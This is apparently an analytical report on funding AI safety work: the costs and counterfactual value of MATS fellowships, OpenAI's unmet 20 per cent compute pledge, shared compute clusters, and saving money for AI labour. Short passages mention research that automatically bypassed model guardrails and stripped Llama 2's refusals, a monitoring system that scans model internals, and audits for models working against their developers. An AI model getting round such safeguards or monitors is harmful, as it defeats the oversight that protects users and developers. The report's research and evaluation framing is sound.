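Before the 2026 programmes began, Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. Fellows have since become more expensive. In summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, plus housing, meals and travel. For winter 2027, MATS (2026) offers a $19,200 stipend and up to $24,000 for compute, or up to $48,000 on technical tracks. The stipend and the smaller compute budget alone come to $43,200.

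Kidd's figure also seems to leave out the extensions. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* (2025) records $2.3 million for extending the projects of the winter 2024–25 cohort. If that cohort had about 100 fellows, extensions cost another $23,000 per starting fellow, which brings the total to about $64,000.

The average cost per fellow is higher still, because it includes staff and offices that MATS would need even without the extra fellow. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists $20 million from Coefficient and Good Ventures in 2025. If that paid for two cohorts of 100, each fellow cost about $100,000. Some of the money may have been for 2026, in which case the true average was lower.

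### Where alumni go

MATS says on its website that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Earlier in 2026, it reported 80 per cent for people who finished before 2025. MATS does not explain how it calculated either figure, though it has said that it surveys alumni and looks up their jobs in public information.

MATS ran its fullest published alumni survey in 2024, contacting people from its first four programmes. Only 72 people, or 46 per cent, answered. Of these, 49 per cent had a job or internship in alignment or control (the study of how to contain AI systems that can't be trusted). Another 29 per cent did alignment research independently, bringing the total to 78 per cent.

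MATS doesn't describe the roughly 85 people who didn't answer. The true share was 36 per cent if none of them worked in the field and 90 per cent if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but alumni who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it. A later survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, from the same unsigned analysis, warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

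Independent research can also be a precarious placement. One respondent had spent years applying for safety jobs and found living on short grants too stressful to continue. Other placements may do harm, such as jobs at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. A hand-compiled record of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes lists about 30 in such jobs.

### Fellows who would have entered anyway

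Placement rates overstate a fellowship's effect because the people who apply already want to work in AI safety. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent said they would have joined MATS without any stipend. People that motivated might well have found another way into the field.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the winter of 2023–24, when MATS asked fellows what they might have done that season without the programme. Some 24 per cent said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13 per cent said the same work with a mentor, and 21 per cent said unrelated work at a technology company. Fellows could give several answers, so between 24 and 37 per cent thought they might have done independent alignment research anyway. Some of the others would have entered the field later.

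Fellows' accounts are also evidence that MATS made a difference. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent said one of their publications "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without it, although "possibly" is a weak claim. The chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, says his organisation almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. MATS also lists the software-verification company Theorem among its alumni's start-ups, but Theorem's founders credit a Coefficient grantmaker with raising their ambitions. Both may have helped, but a donor who adds up each programme's successes will count Theorem twice.

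We can allow for people who would have entered anyway with a simple formula:

Cost per added researcher = cost per fellow ÷ (share placed × share of those placed who would not otherwise have entered)

Suppose each fellow costs $50,000, 70 per cent find work in AI safety, and 40 per cent of those wouldn't otherwise have entered the field. A cohort of 100 would cost $5 million and place 70 people, 28 of whom would be in the field because of the programme. Each added researcher would therefore cost about $179,000.

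The next table uses MATS's own placement rate of 75 per cent and three guesses at the share who wouldn't otherwise have entered.

| Cost per fellow | 20% would not have entered | 40% would not have entered | 60% would not have entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,800 (Kidd's figure) | $272,000 | $136,000 | $91,000 |
| $64,000 (with extensions) | $427,000 | $213,000 | $142,000 |
| $100,000 (rough average) | $667,000 | $333,000 | $222,000 |

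Even the highest of these figures is less than it costs to employ a researcher for two years. If the added researchers are good and stay for several years, MATS is a bargain under any of these assumptions.

The formula still assumes that nobody else would have done the added researcher's job equally well. If equally good candidates would have filled half of those jobs, the cost per added researcher doubles. A funder could ask employers whom they would have hired instead and how much worse that person would have been, since surveys of alumni can't settle this.

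### How MATS could measure its effect

MATS could estimate the missing share by comparing fellows who barely got in with applicants who were narrowly rejected. The two groups are probably similar, because applications are a poor guide to performance. In three cohorts, application data explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows. Scores on a coding test helped people get in but didn't predict those ratings.

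With about 55 people in each group, such a study would have a good chance of detecting a large effect, such as 75 per cent of fellows entering the field compared with 50 per cent of near-misses. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would require about 325 people in each group, so several programmes would have to pool their records.

An audit of 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published a comparison of this kind. Only AI Safety Camp, which runs on at most $300,000 a year, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Holton and Yagudin warned in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so those who go on to research may not have needed it. The assessors weren't wholly independent, since the directors of their firm had attended the camp.

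A study of near-misses would not measure MATS's effect on a few exceptional fellows who are far above the cut-off and may produce most of its value. But these fellows are the most likely to succeed without help, so their achievements don't show that MATS had a large effect on them. Some near-misses will also join another fellowship, which would make MATS look less useful than it is.

MATS could get a clearer answer by choosing among good applicants at random. However, its mentors are volunteers who expect to pick their own fellows, and some might leave if they couldn't. The most important outcomes, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear. A study of past cohorts would avoid both problems.

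### Whether mentors, applicants or jobs limit growth

MATS doesn't seem to be limited by a lack of good applicants. Mentors had ranked the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list, so MATS could have expanded by half using only candidates whom mentors considered worth ranking. Mentors' average ratings of fellows also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four earlier cohorts, though different mentors may use the scale differently. Other programmes may have fewer good applicants to spare. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of evidence on hiring and training, finds that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for.

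Good mentors are scarcer, even though MATS's mentors increased about fourteenfold between 2022 and 2026 while its fellows increased fourfold. The hours needed are modest. Giving each of 120 fellows an hour a week takes as much time as three full-time jobs, and giving each four hours takes as much as twelve. But few people can steer a research project well, and those who can have plenty of other work. In the 2024 survey, the mentors who helped least generally had little time or little experience of mentoring.

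Funding more research managers can ease this shortage a little. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a great research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher, so MATS could recruit them from a wider pool. These managers can keep projects on schedule and leave the mentor to judge the research.

The supply of jobs looks like a tighter limit. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who reported that a shortage of supervisors led organisations to hire people who needed almost no supervision. Employers gave most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a recommendation from a trusted colleague. This makes fellowships useful to them even when the fellow would have entered the field anyway, though some found three months too short to tell whether someone could do independent research.

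*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. If the technical workforce, counted at about 620 people in 2025, kept growing at its past rate, it would add only about 130 jobs a year. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because about a fifth of the fellows in the hand-compiled record had done more than one fellowship, and others find work at companies and universities that the count leaves out. Still, many trainees may find that the jobs they prepared for don't exist, as happened in US medicine after 2003.

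METR's difficulty in hiring doesn't contradict this, because METR is looking for excellent and usually experienced people. When juniors compete for a fixed number of jobs, a larger MATS cohort mostly changes who gets them.

A funder who expands training should therefore pay for jobs as well. Training three cohorts of 120 people a year, at $64,000 a fellow, would cost about $23 million. If 75 per cent of the fellows stayed in the field, employing those 270 people would cost another $108 million a year. Each new year's graduates would add the same amount to the annual cost, and they would all need supervisors.

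### A short course and a company fellowship

ML4Good runs short in-person courses on machine learning and AI alignment for people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $140,000 for these courses. The grant announcement doesn't include the number of people to be trained, but if the money paid for two courses of 15 people each, each place cost about $4,700, roughly a ninth of Kidd's figure for MATS.

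These courses aim to find and prepare people who may later join a fellowship or a safety group, so few participants can start research jobs straight away. At $4,700 a place, a course would need to produce only one added researcher for every 29 participants to match the $136,000 in the table's top row. Someone who works with ML4Good expects the best three of about 15 participants to achieve more than the other twelve combined. A cheap course that finds those three is valuable even if the rest do something else. If one of them then goes through MATS, the funder should add the costs of the course and MATS and count the researcher once.

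Anthropic runs its own fellowship for safety researchers. It costs philanthropists nothing and lets the company work with people for months before deciding whether to hire them. The fellowship may be more useful than MATS for someone who wants to work at Anthropic. But a company has little reason to train people to work for its critics, in government or on kinds of research it doesn't pursue, and a philanthropist can pay for that training.

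Anthropic researchers lead a stream at MATS, and MATS fellows often go on to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood. Philanthropists are therefore paying part of the recruitment costs of very rich companies. OpenAI gave MATS an estimated $120,000 worth of access to its AI tools in 2026, whereas Coefficient and Good Ventures gave $20 million the year before. Supporting 30 fellows in company-led streams would cost about $1.9 million, at $64,000 each, and the companies could easily afford to pay for it. If they did, however, MATS would depend partly on companies that some of its fellows may want to criticise.

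### Training when time is short

A fellow who starts at MATS in January 2027 and takes an extension will finish between about October 2027 and April 2028. *How to turn money into AI safety?* suggests that people need two to five years of training at a research organisation to learn the work and prove they can do it. That fellow would therefore be ready between 2029 and 2032, and might need longer to become a good supervisor. If powerful AI arrives in 2029, expanding MATS now will do almost nothing to relieve the shortage of senior researchers in time.

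The case for training is still reasonable on short timelines, because fellows do research while they learn. MATS counts more than 215 publications from its last four years. A fellow costs $40,800 for 12 weeks, or about $177,000 annualised, which is less than half the cost of a typical employee. This comparison overstates MATS's value for money, because newcomers produce less than experienced staff and the price excludes the time of unpaid mentors. But a funder who values the research itself gets some of it within months.

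Getting people into the field sooner also matters more when time is short. Suppose 75 of 100 fellows find safety jobs, 30 of them only because of MATS and the other 45 a year earlier than they would have otherwise. Over ten years, the 30 added researchers contribute 300 years of work, and the others' head start adds 45. Over three years, the figures are 90 and 45, so the head start accounts for a third of the total. MATS says its aim is to accelerate researchers, but the formula for added researchers leaves out that benefit.

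AI could also take over much of junior researchers' usual work. The employers MATS interviewed expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out other people's technical ideas. They said experienced engineers already get more from AI tools because they notice when AI-written code is badly designed. Juniors often accept such code, and someone has to rewrite it later. A fellowship that mainly teaches people to run experiments quickly could be preparing them for jobs that will soon be scarce.

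AI tools might let newcomers take on projects that once needed a team, and learn to judge research by directing more of it. MATS's compute budgets would allow more of this, since the monthly limit for technical fellows will rise from $4,000 in summer 2026 to $16,000 in winter 2027. Cutting junior posts would remove the kind of work that trained today's senior researchers. If powerful AI takes ten years to arrive, a field that stopped training people in 2026 would be badly short of senior researchers by then.

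Both possibilities favour recruits who already have experience. In its appeal for 2026 funding, MATS proposed a one-to-two-year residency for senior researchers. In autumn 2026, it also added a track for founders and field-builders. Even if a place for a senior researcher cost five times as much as a fellowship, it could be better value. Someone who has already led a machine-learning team might learn enough about AI safety in six months to start supervising others, while a new graduate would need several years.

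## Compute for safety researchers: OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge and shared clusters

Researchers need compute to run experiments on AI systems, and AI companies have far more of it than anyone else. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

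OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it had never received close to 20 per cent. Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Teams could ask for extra chips between reviews, but executives routinely refused this team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had blocked more ambitious ideas.

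Most of these people said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, then lost his influence when Altman returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't comment, but Leike complained publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

### A promise with several meanings

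OpenAI says it is keeping its promise. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), five US senators asked whether it would honour the 20 per cent pledge and, if not, what share safety research was getting. OpenAI replied that it would honour the pledge over several years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman then wrote, in a post reproduced by NDTV, that at least 20 per cent would go "to safety efforts across the entire company".

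The original announcement partly supports Altman, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and described making current products safer as separate, existing work, whereas Altman's version of the pledge could include both.

The amount was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. Many outsiders assumed OpenAI meant a fifth of all its compute, including chips it had yet to buy. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total doubled every year.

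| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 compute every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 compute every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of all compute every year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. On the third reading, OpenAI could give almost nothing until the summer of 2026 and still meet the pledge by July 2027. The 17 units in year 4 would be 2 per cent of its compute by then. Nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken the promise as written, but the researchers who expected the chips in 2023 and 2024 didn't get them.

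A funder should therefore ask for a fixed quantity, a delivery date and an enforceable claim. A contract could give a research group 1,000 chips of a named model, or newer chips that do the same work, throughout 2027. If the supplier failed to deliver, it would have to pay what the group spent on replacements. A dollar amount is a poor substitute for a fixed quantity. Nvidia's $250 million gift to British research, for example, will supply fewer chip-hours if Nvidia values each one more highly.

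### What OpenAI discloses now

In August 2026 OpenAI published a separate figure of about 20 per cent for the extra compute needed to run a model under its new monitoring system (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The figure varies with the task. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that detectors requiring little compute scan a model's internal activity as it produces text and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI agents.

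The share of OpenAI's compute that goes to monitoring therefore depends on how much of its work it monitors. If monitored work takes up half of its compute, the extra 20 per cent adds a tenth to the total, so monitoring makes up about 9 per cent of the new total. If monitored work takes up a tenth, monitoring makes up about 2 per cent.

Altman also said in August that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but the remarks, quoted by Zvi, don't include an amount either. OpenAI could count the monitoring towards its 20 per cent under his broad version of the 2023 promise. Monitoring may well prevent accidents, but it doesn't give researchers chips to test new ideas. OpenAI could clarify the split by publishing the chip-hours it uses each quarter for monitoring, testing models before release, and research.

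### Clusters and credits for outside researchers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, lends compute to safety researchers for free. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* describes a system of 256 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, with staff to help people use it. The cluster runs on Oracle's commercial cloud, according to *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*, which doesn't give the cost. At an illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour, 256 chips would cost $5.6 million a year, though A100s should be cheaper because they are older.

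CAIS lists 16 professors among the users, at universities including Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. If only their groups used the cluster and shared it equally, each would have 16 chips. Companies have far more, but the cluster has supported influential work. One group used it to show that software could automatically get past the safety guardrails on GPT-4 and other models. Another removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 model on a budget of a few hundred dollars.

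Access to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compute cluster is limited. An earlier application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed to everyone and stated that CAIS mainly had room for professors. CAIS later reopened applications, but only to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences. One team that wanted to test a method for reducing deception on a much larger model found the form closed. Some outside researchers have wanted more compute than they could get, although demand for a free service doesn't prove that the work is worth its cost.

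Funders can also give a laboratory money for compute. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records a grant of about $2.6 million over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's group, enough to rent about 39 chips continuously at $2.50 per chip per hour. A separate grant of about $1.4 million over three years paid Hofvarpnir Studios to build and maintain a cluster for the same laboratory and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*. Sharing a cluster makes sense because laboratories rarely need all their chips at the same time, but someone has to decide whose work gets priority.

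Cloud credits avoid the work of running a cluster. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, includes them in its support. Credits are less flexible than cash because researchers can spend them only with certain providers, and a credit worth a fixed dollar amount buys less when prices rise. Governments also provide compute for research in general. Lawfare describes a US pilot with 26 corporate and nonprofit partners, open to researchers, students, nonprofits and some small businesses. Safety researchers can apply, along with people in every other field.

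### A nonprofit that buys chips

*Just Compute* proposes a much larger shared cluster. A new 501(c)(3) would raise billions of dollars, buy the latest chips and give academics and nonprofits access to them. It would support AI safety, AI ethics and scientific uses of AI, and donors could restrict their gifts to one area. According to the proposal, buying so many chips would also slow the leading companies by leaving fewer for them.

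That effect would be very small. One billion dollars is about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments alone. Chipmakers could also produce more in response to the extra orders.

One reader asked why researchers would want chips from this nonprofit when they could take cash and rent from any cloud provider, or spend the money on something they needed more. The proposal's author replied that a specialist would be more efficient and easier to explain to donors. That might help with fundraising, but it doesn't justify stopping a researcher from hiring an engineer instead. The reader gave a better argument for owning chips. Compute could become much more valuable if AI systems learned to do useful research, and cash credits wouldn't rise in value with it. The author still agreed that running a data centre would probably be too much work.

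A nonprofit has already bought chips on this scale. Reuters' *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips* (2023) reported that Voltage Park had bought 24,000 Nvidia H100s. It planned to lease them to companies, and Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI* adds that any profit would go to its parent, the nonprofit Navigation Fund. The purchase shows that a donor can buy many chips at once, but not that safety researchers could keep them in use, because Voltage Park was looking for commercial customers.

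### Four ways to hold a reserve

A funder who wants compute later can keep cash, prepay for rental, buy chips, or buy contractual access, which is the right to rent at an agreed price without any obligation to do so.

| Form | If prices fall | As chips age | If researchers aren't ready | If demand peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | It buys more | No loss | It earns interest | Suppliers may refuse or charge far more |
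| Prepaid rental | The funder has overpaid | The contract may cover only old chips | Paid hours may expire | A solvent supplier must deliver |
| Owned chips | Their resale value drops | The funder bears the loss | They sit idle or need other users | They remain available |
| Contractual access | The funder can rent elsewhere and lose only the fee | Depends on whether newer chips qualify | The funder loses only the fee | Depends on the penalty for refusal |

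How many chips a sum can rent for a year follows from

Number of chips = money ÷ (hourly price × 8,760)

because a year has 8,760 hours. At $2.50 an hour, $200 million rents about 9,100 chips. That is the upper end of the reserve in the ten-year budget, and it would rent 36 times as many chips as the CAIS cluster has. Shared among the 620 technical researchers in the 2025 count, it would come to about 15 chips and $320,000 each, nearly as much as their employment costs. The hourly price is only an example, since real prices depend on the chip, the provider and the length of the contract. At $5 an hour the same money would rent half as many.

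Owning chips can look much cheaper than renting them. Voltage Park paid about $20,800 per chip, which comes to $0.59 an hour if each chip runs continuously for four years and is then worthless. If electricity, buildings and staff cost another $1 an hour, the total is $1.59, well below the rental price of $2.50.

But the cost of renting may fall over those four years. If compute per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year, work that costs $2.50 in the first year will cost $1.92 in the second, $1.48 in the third and $1.14 in the fourth. The average is $1.76, so owning saves money only if researchers keep the chips busy at least 91 per cent of the time. Research groups often stop to study their results, so they would struggle to keep the chips that busy unless many groups shared the cluster. The owner could lease spare hours to companies, but that might help them build more powerful AI.

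A small laboratory may have better options than a full data centre. Fortune (2026) describes B3IQ, a start-up that offers academics rent-to-own machines and helps them upgrade to newer chips. This makes ageing equipment less of a problem, though someone still has to pay for the new chips.

### What waiting gains and what a shortage costs

The same assumed improvement is a strong reason to hold cash. If $200 million earns 5 per cent a year, it grows to $220.5 million after two years. Compute per dollar grows by 30 per cent a year over the same period, so the money then buys 1.05² × 1.3² = 1.86 times as much compute as it would have at the start. The next table shows what happens if a shortage keeps prices from falling as expected.

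| Price of the same work after two years | Equivalent number of today's chips | Compared with renting now |
|---|---|---|
| $1.48 an hour, as expected | 17,000 | 1.9 times |
| $2.76 an hour | 9,100 | The same |
| $4.44 an hour, three times the expected price | 5,700 | 0.6 times |
| No chips for sale | 0 | Nothing |

Even a slight price rise would therefore cancel the gain from waiting. Suppliers might also refuse to sell. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's *Investments in Compute and Military AI* reported that demand for chips exceeded supply and some AI developers couldn't buy all they needed. A research nonprofit would be a less important customer than those developers, so a supplier might turn it away first.

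Whether a firm contract is worth buying depends on how likely a shortage is and how much compute would matter during one. Suppose a contract for delivery in two years supplies 1.5 times as much compute as the same money could rent now, and there is a one in five chance of a shortage that triples the price. Cash held until then would buy 1.86 times as much without a shortage and 0.62 times as much with one, an average of 1.61. Holding cash is therefore better if every hour of compute is equally useful.

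But a shortage is most likely when AI is advancing quickly, and safety research may be most urgent then too. If an hour of compute is worth three times as much in a shortage, cash scores 1.86 and the contract 2.1. Few funders can estimate these odds well, so a reasonable compromise is to contract for the compute that research groups already know they will need and keep the rest in cash. If the reserve is meant to pay for AI workers, as Forethought proposes, it could need to be far larger.

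### Whether researchers outside companies need more chips

Safety researchers outside AI companies seem to feel less need for large amounts of compute than those inside, according to the November 2025 list *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*. Both groups could be right, because people who want to run huge experiments have a strong reason to join a company, and those who stay outside therefore tend to do work that needs fewer chips.

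Coefficient and MATS now offer more money for compute, which suggests that outside demand is growing. MATS's new limit of $16,000 a month for technical fellows would pay for about nine chips running continuously at $2.50 per chip per hour. But a higher limit doesn't show that fellows will use it, or that the extra experiments will be worth the cost.

A funder could get better evidence of whether research groups need compute by offering them either $1 million in cash or $1.2 million in compute. If most took the cash, the funder would know that something other than compute was holding them back. If most took the compute, the funder could check the next year's usage records before buying more. This test would cost little compared with a reserve that nobody used.

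A shortage of engineers could be part of the problem, as one academic said it was in university laboratories. According to the November 2025 list, large experiments are fiddly and slow to run, and groups also need the right infrastructure and deals with suppliers. Renting 1,000 chips costs about $22 million a year. If an engineer raised the share of time the chips spend on useful work from 50 to 70 per cent, the gain would be worth $4.4 million a year, 11 times the engineer's $400,000 cost.

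Some research also requires unreleased models, which funders can't buy and researchers can study only with the developer's permission. Anyone with enough chips can study a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Zvi reports that under OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside assessors, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company. OpenAI will supply models, saved versions from different stages of training, relevant training data and the compute to run tests. Apollo will look for signs that training has rewarded models for working against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

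The other assessors also need access to OpenAI's own systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure environment on the company's premises, so a donor's cluster elsewhere would be of little use for this work. A donor could instead pay to employ Apollo's team for the four months, which would cost about $800,000 at $400,000 a person per year.

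## Forethought's proposal to save money for AI labour

Donors would need a far larger compute reserve if they paid for AI systems to do the research. Two researchers at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress, think this AI labour could become the best use of most philanthropic money. They want large donors to invest their money now and give most of it away during an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast.

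In July 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, who writes about how quickly AI could advance, argued for saving money to spend on AI labour in a Forethought podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They described it as early research and raised several doubts about it themselves. Carol N (2026) replied about a week later in Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, writing that a draft by MacAskill would have a large donor give away about 5 per cent of today's budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30 to 50 per cent.

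For a donor with $10 billion, the choice is between spending $500 million and spending $3 billion to $5 billion in a little over three years. The lower figure is about $160 million a year, roughly what Coefficient's technical safety team alone gave in 2025. The higher range would make the donor at least as large a funder as Coefficient is now. But a single percentage is a poor rule for donors of different sizes. A donor with $1 billion could spend half of it by 2029 at about $160 million a year, which the field can probably absorb, while a donor with $100 billion would have to find uses for $16 billion a year to spend the same share.

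### The argument for waiting

MacAskill and Davidson think that a donor who expects AI to transform the economy should also expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, because markets don't seem to have priced in such a change. A tenfold return over three years would require growth of 115 per cent a year, and a hundredfold return would require 364 per cent. Over ten years, the annual rates would be 26 and 58 per cent.

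A hundredfold return is hard to get from the obvious investments. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its listing price, so a hundredfold rise would take it to $110 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. A donor would need to invest in smaller companies or make riskier bets. One reader of Manifund's reply thought that anyone who could earn such returns safely should set up a rival to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. This is a little unfair, because the returns depend on being right about an unusual belief about AI, which is different from being good at trading. But the donor would still be betting a charitable budget on the market being badly wrong.

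The risk also matters because returns to giving diminish. Suppose other donors spend $10 billion, and a saver has a 10% chance of turning $1 billion into $100 billion and a 90% chance of losing it all. The average result is $10 billion. On the logarithmic curve from the first section, a certain $10 billion would add ln 2, or 0.69 units of value, while the gamble would add 0.24 on average.

The argument also rests on the difficulty of hiring. METR has more money than it can spend on hiring good researchers, and funders would need several hundred grant evaluators to spend ten times as much as they do now. AI systems that could fully replace these people would remove the limit, because a funder could run as many copies as it could pay for. At $2.50 an hour, a chip costs about $22,000 a year to run. If one chip could do one researcher's work, $1 billion would buy nearly 46,000 years of research,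 compared with 2,500 years at today's cost of $400,000 a year per researcher.

However, chips would be unlikely to stay that cheap, because companies would want them for the same reason and would bid up the price. If the price reached about $46 an hour, an AI researcher would cost as much as a human one. AI labour could therefore replace the shortage of people with a shortage of chips. Donors who had put their savings in shares of AI companies or chipmakers would have some protection, because those shares would probably rise with the price of chips.

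MacAskill and Davidson also argue that donors should not treat the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, as a deadline for spending their money, as is commonly assumed. When AI labour becomes cheap, other prices will change too, and large institutions will be slow to respond. Donors who adapt faster could find what Forethought calls "crazy philanthropic bargains". Forethought gives the patent system as one example of an institution that would stop making sense. Patents reward inventors for expensive research. If AI labour made that research cheap, a donor might pay for new medicines directly and let anyone manufacture them.

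Forethought suggests spending much of the money on "differential intellectual development", which means directing AI labour to subjects that should advance before others. These include defence against biological weapons, information security and the study of what happens inside AI systems. They also include neglected parts of philosophy and economics, such as how to compare populations of different sizes and how groups should make decisions. Forethought also suggests using the money to prevent a world in which only a small elite can get superhuman medical, financial and strategic advice.

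AI companies will do some of this anyway. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, and if it used 1 per cent of that compute for safety research, it would spend nearly as much as a donor with $10 billion. Donors would add most by funding research on questions that companies have little reason to study, and independent checks on the companies' work.

Forethought thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Someone with $100,000 can give to the best project available today, because the field can absorb that amount.

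### Learning that AI labour may not speed up

MacAskill worries that the argument for saving could fail entirely if donors have to learn how to give away large sums through a series of real-world trials, because more thinking doesn't help while they wait for each result.

The size of this problem depends on how much of a project consists of waiting. If waiting takes up a share *s* of the time and AI labour makes everything else *k* times faster, then

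Speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

A two-year project that includes six months of waiting would take 7.8 months if AI did the rest ten times faster. If AI did the rest a thousand times faster, the project would still take just over six months. A new training programme or a new law involves a lot of waiting, while a mathematical proof involves very little.

Suppose a foundation starts by giving $100 million a year and doubles its giving every six months, after reviewing the results. It needs ten doublings, or five years, to reach $100 billion a year. If it starts at $1 billion, it needs seven doublings, or three and a half years. Slow learning is therefore a reason to spend more now, even if the foundation expects to give most of its money later.

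The podcast covers other risks of waiting. New donors might fund the best work before the savers do, and a much richer world might offer fewer good opportunities, presumably because governments and companies could pay for them. Overspending could also attract grifters or distort the field. The Future Fund had a mild version of this problem when applicants stretched their existing plans to fit its interests.

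Donors may also change their minds. A donor with a 10 per cent chance each year of losing interest in AI safety has a 41 per cent chance of doing so within five years. A reliable tenfold return would easily make up for that risk, but a more ordinary one wouldn't. Forethought suggests handing the money irrevocably to independent foundations with binding constitutions. This is stricter than the Anthropic founders' pledges, which the founders can revoke. But nobody can write a constitution today that anticipates what an intelligence explosion will be like, and a foundation with strict rules might be too slow to take advantage of the bargains.

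### Other donors own the same shares

Manifund's main objection is that other donors will also get richer while a donor waits. People who expect an intelligence explosion already hold AI stocks, and donors with a great deal of wealth in Anthropic and OpenAI have yet to give it away. In Manifund's example, a donor could spend $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding, or wait until the money has grown tenfold to $10 billion. By then, the $100 billion a year that others are expected to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year. Waiting would therefore cut the donor's share of all giving from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, and Manifund assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to that share.

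The logarithmic model favours the early gift even more. If other donors spend *S*, a gift of *x* adds ln((*S* + *x*)/*S*) in value. Adding $1 billion to $1 billion therefore gives ln 2, or 0.69. Adding $10 billion to $1 trillion gives ln 1.01, or about 0.01, roughly a seventieth as much.

Most of that gap comes from the figure of $100 billion a year. That figure matches the top of Ransohoff's forecast for giving to all causes, and AI safety will receive only part of that giving. The next table instead uses the earlier AI safety figures of $1.85 billion of giving in 2026 and a middle estimate of $2.6 billion a year in new AI wealth.

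| Assumption about other donors | Their yearly giving now ($ billions) | Their yearly giving later ($ billions) | Value of $1 billion now | Value of $10 billion later | Early gift's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's example | 1 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 70 times |
| New AI wealth arrives and all giving grows tenfold | 1.85 | 44.5 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 2.1 times |
| New AI wealth arrives and only that part grows tenfold | 1.85 | 27.9 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 1.4 times |
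| No new donors, and existing giving grows tenfold | 1.85 | 18.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 | None |

Manifund is still right that an early gift is worth more than a late one. On this curve, waiting helps only if the donor's money grows faster than everyone else's combined, including money from people who haven't started giving. A hundredfold return is no advantage if the other donors get it too. But for AI safety the early gift is worth perhaps twice as much, and a moderate change in the assumptions could make the late gift worth more.

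Cheap AI labour alone wouldn't reverse it. If a dollar buys 20 times as much research, it does so for every donor, so a gift adds the same proportion to the total as before. The work would have to become 1.4 to 2.1 times as important in the middle two rows, or 70 times as important in Manifund's example. That could happen if most of the decisions that determine how AI turns out are made during the explosion.

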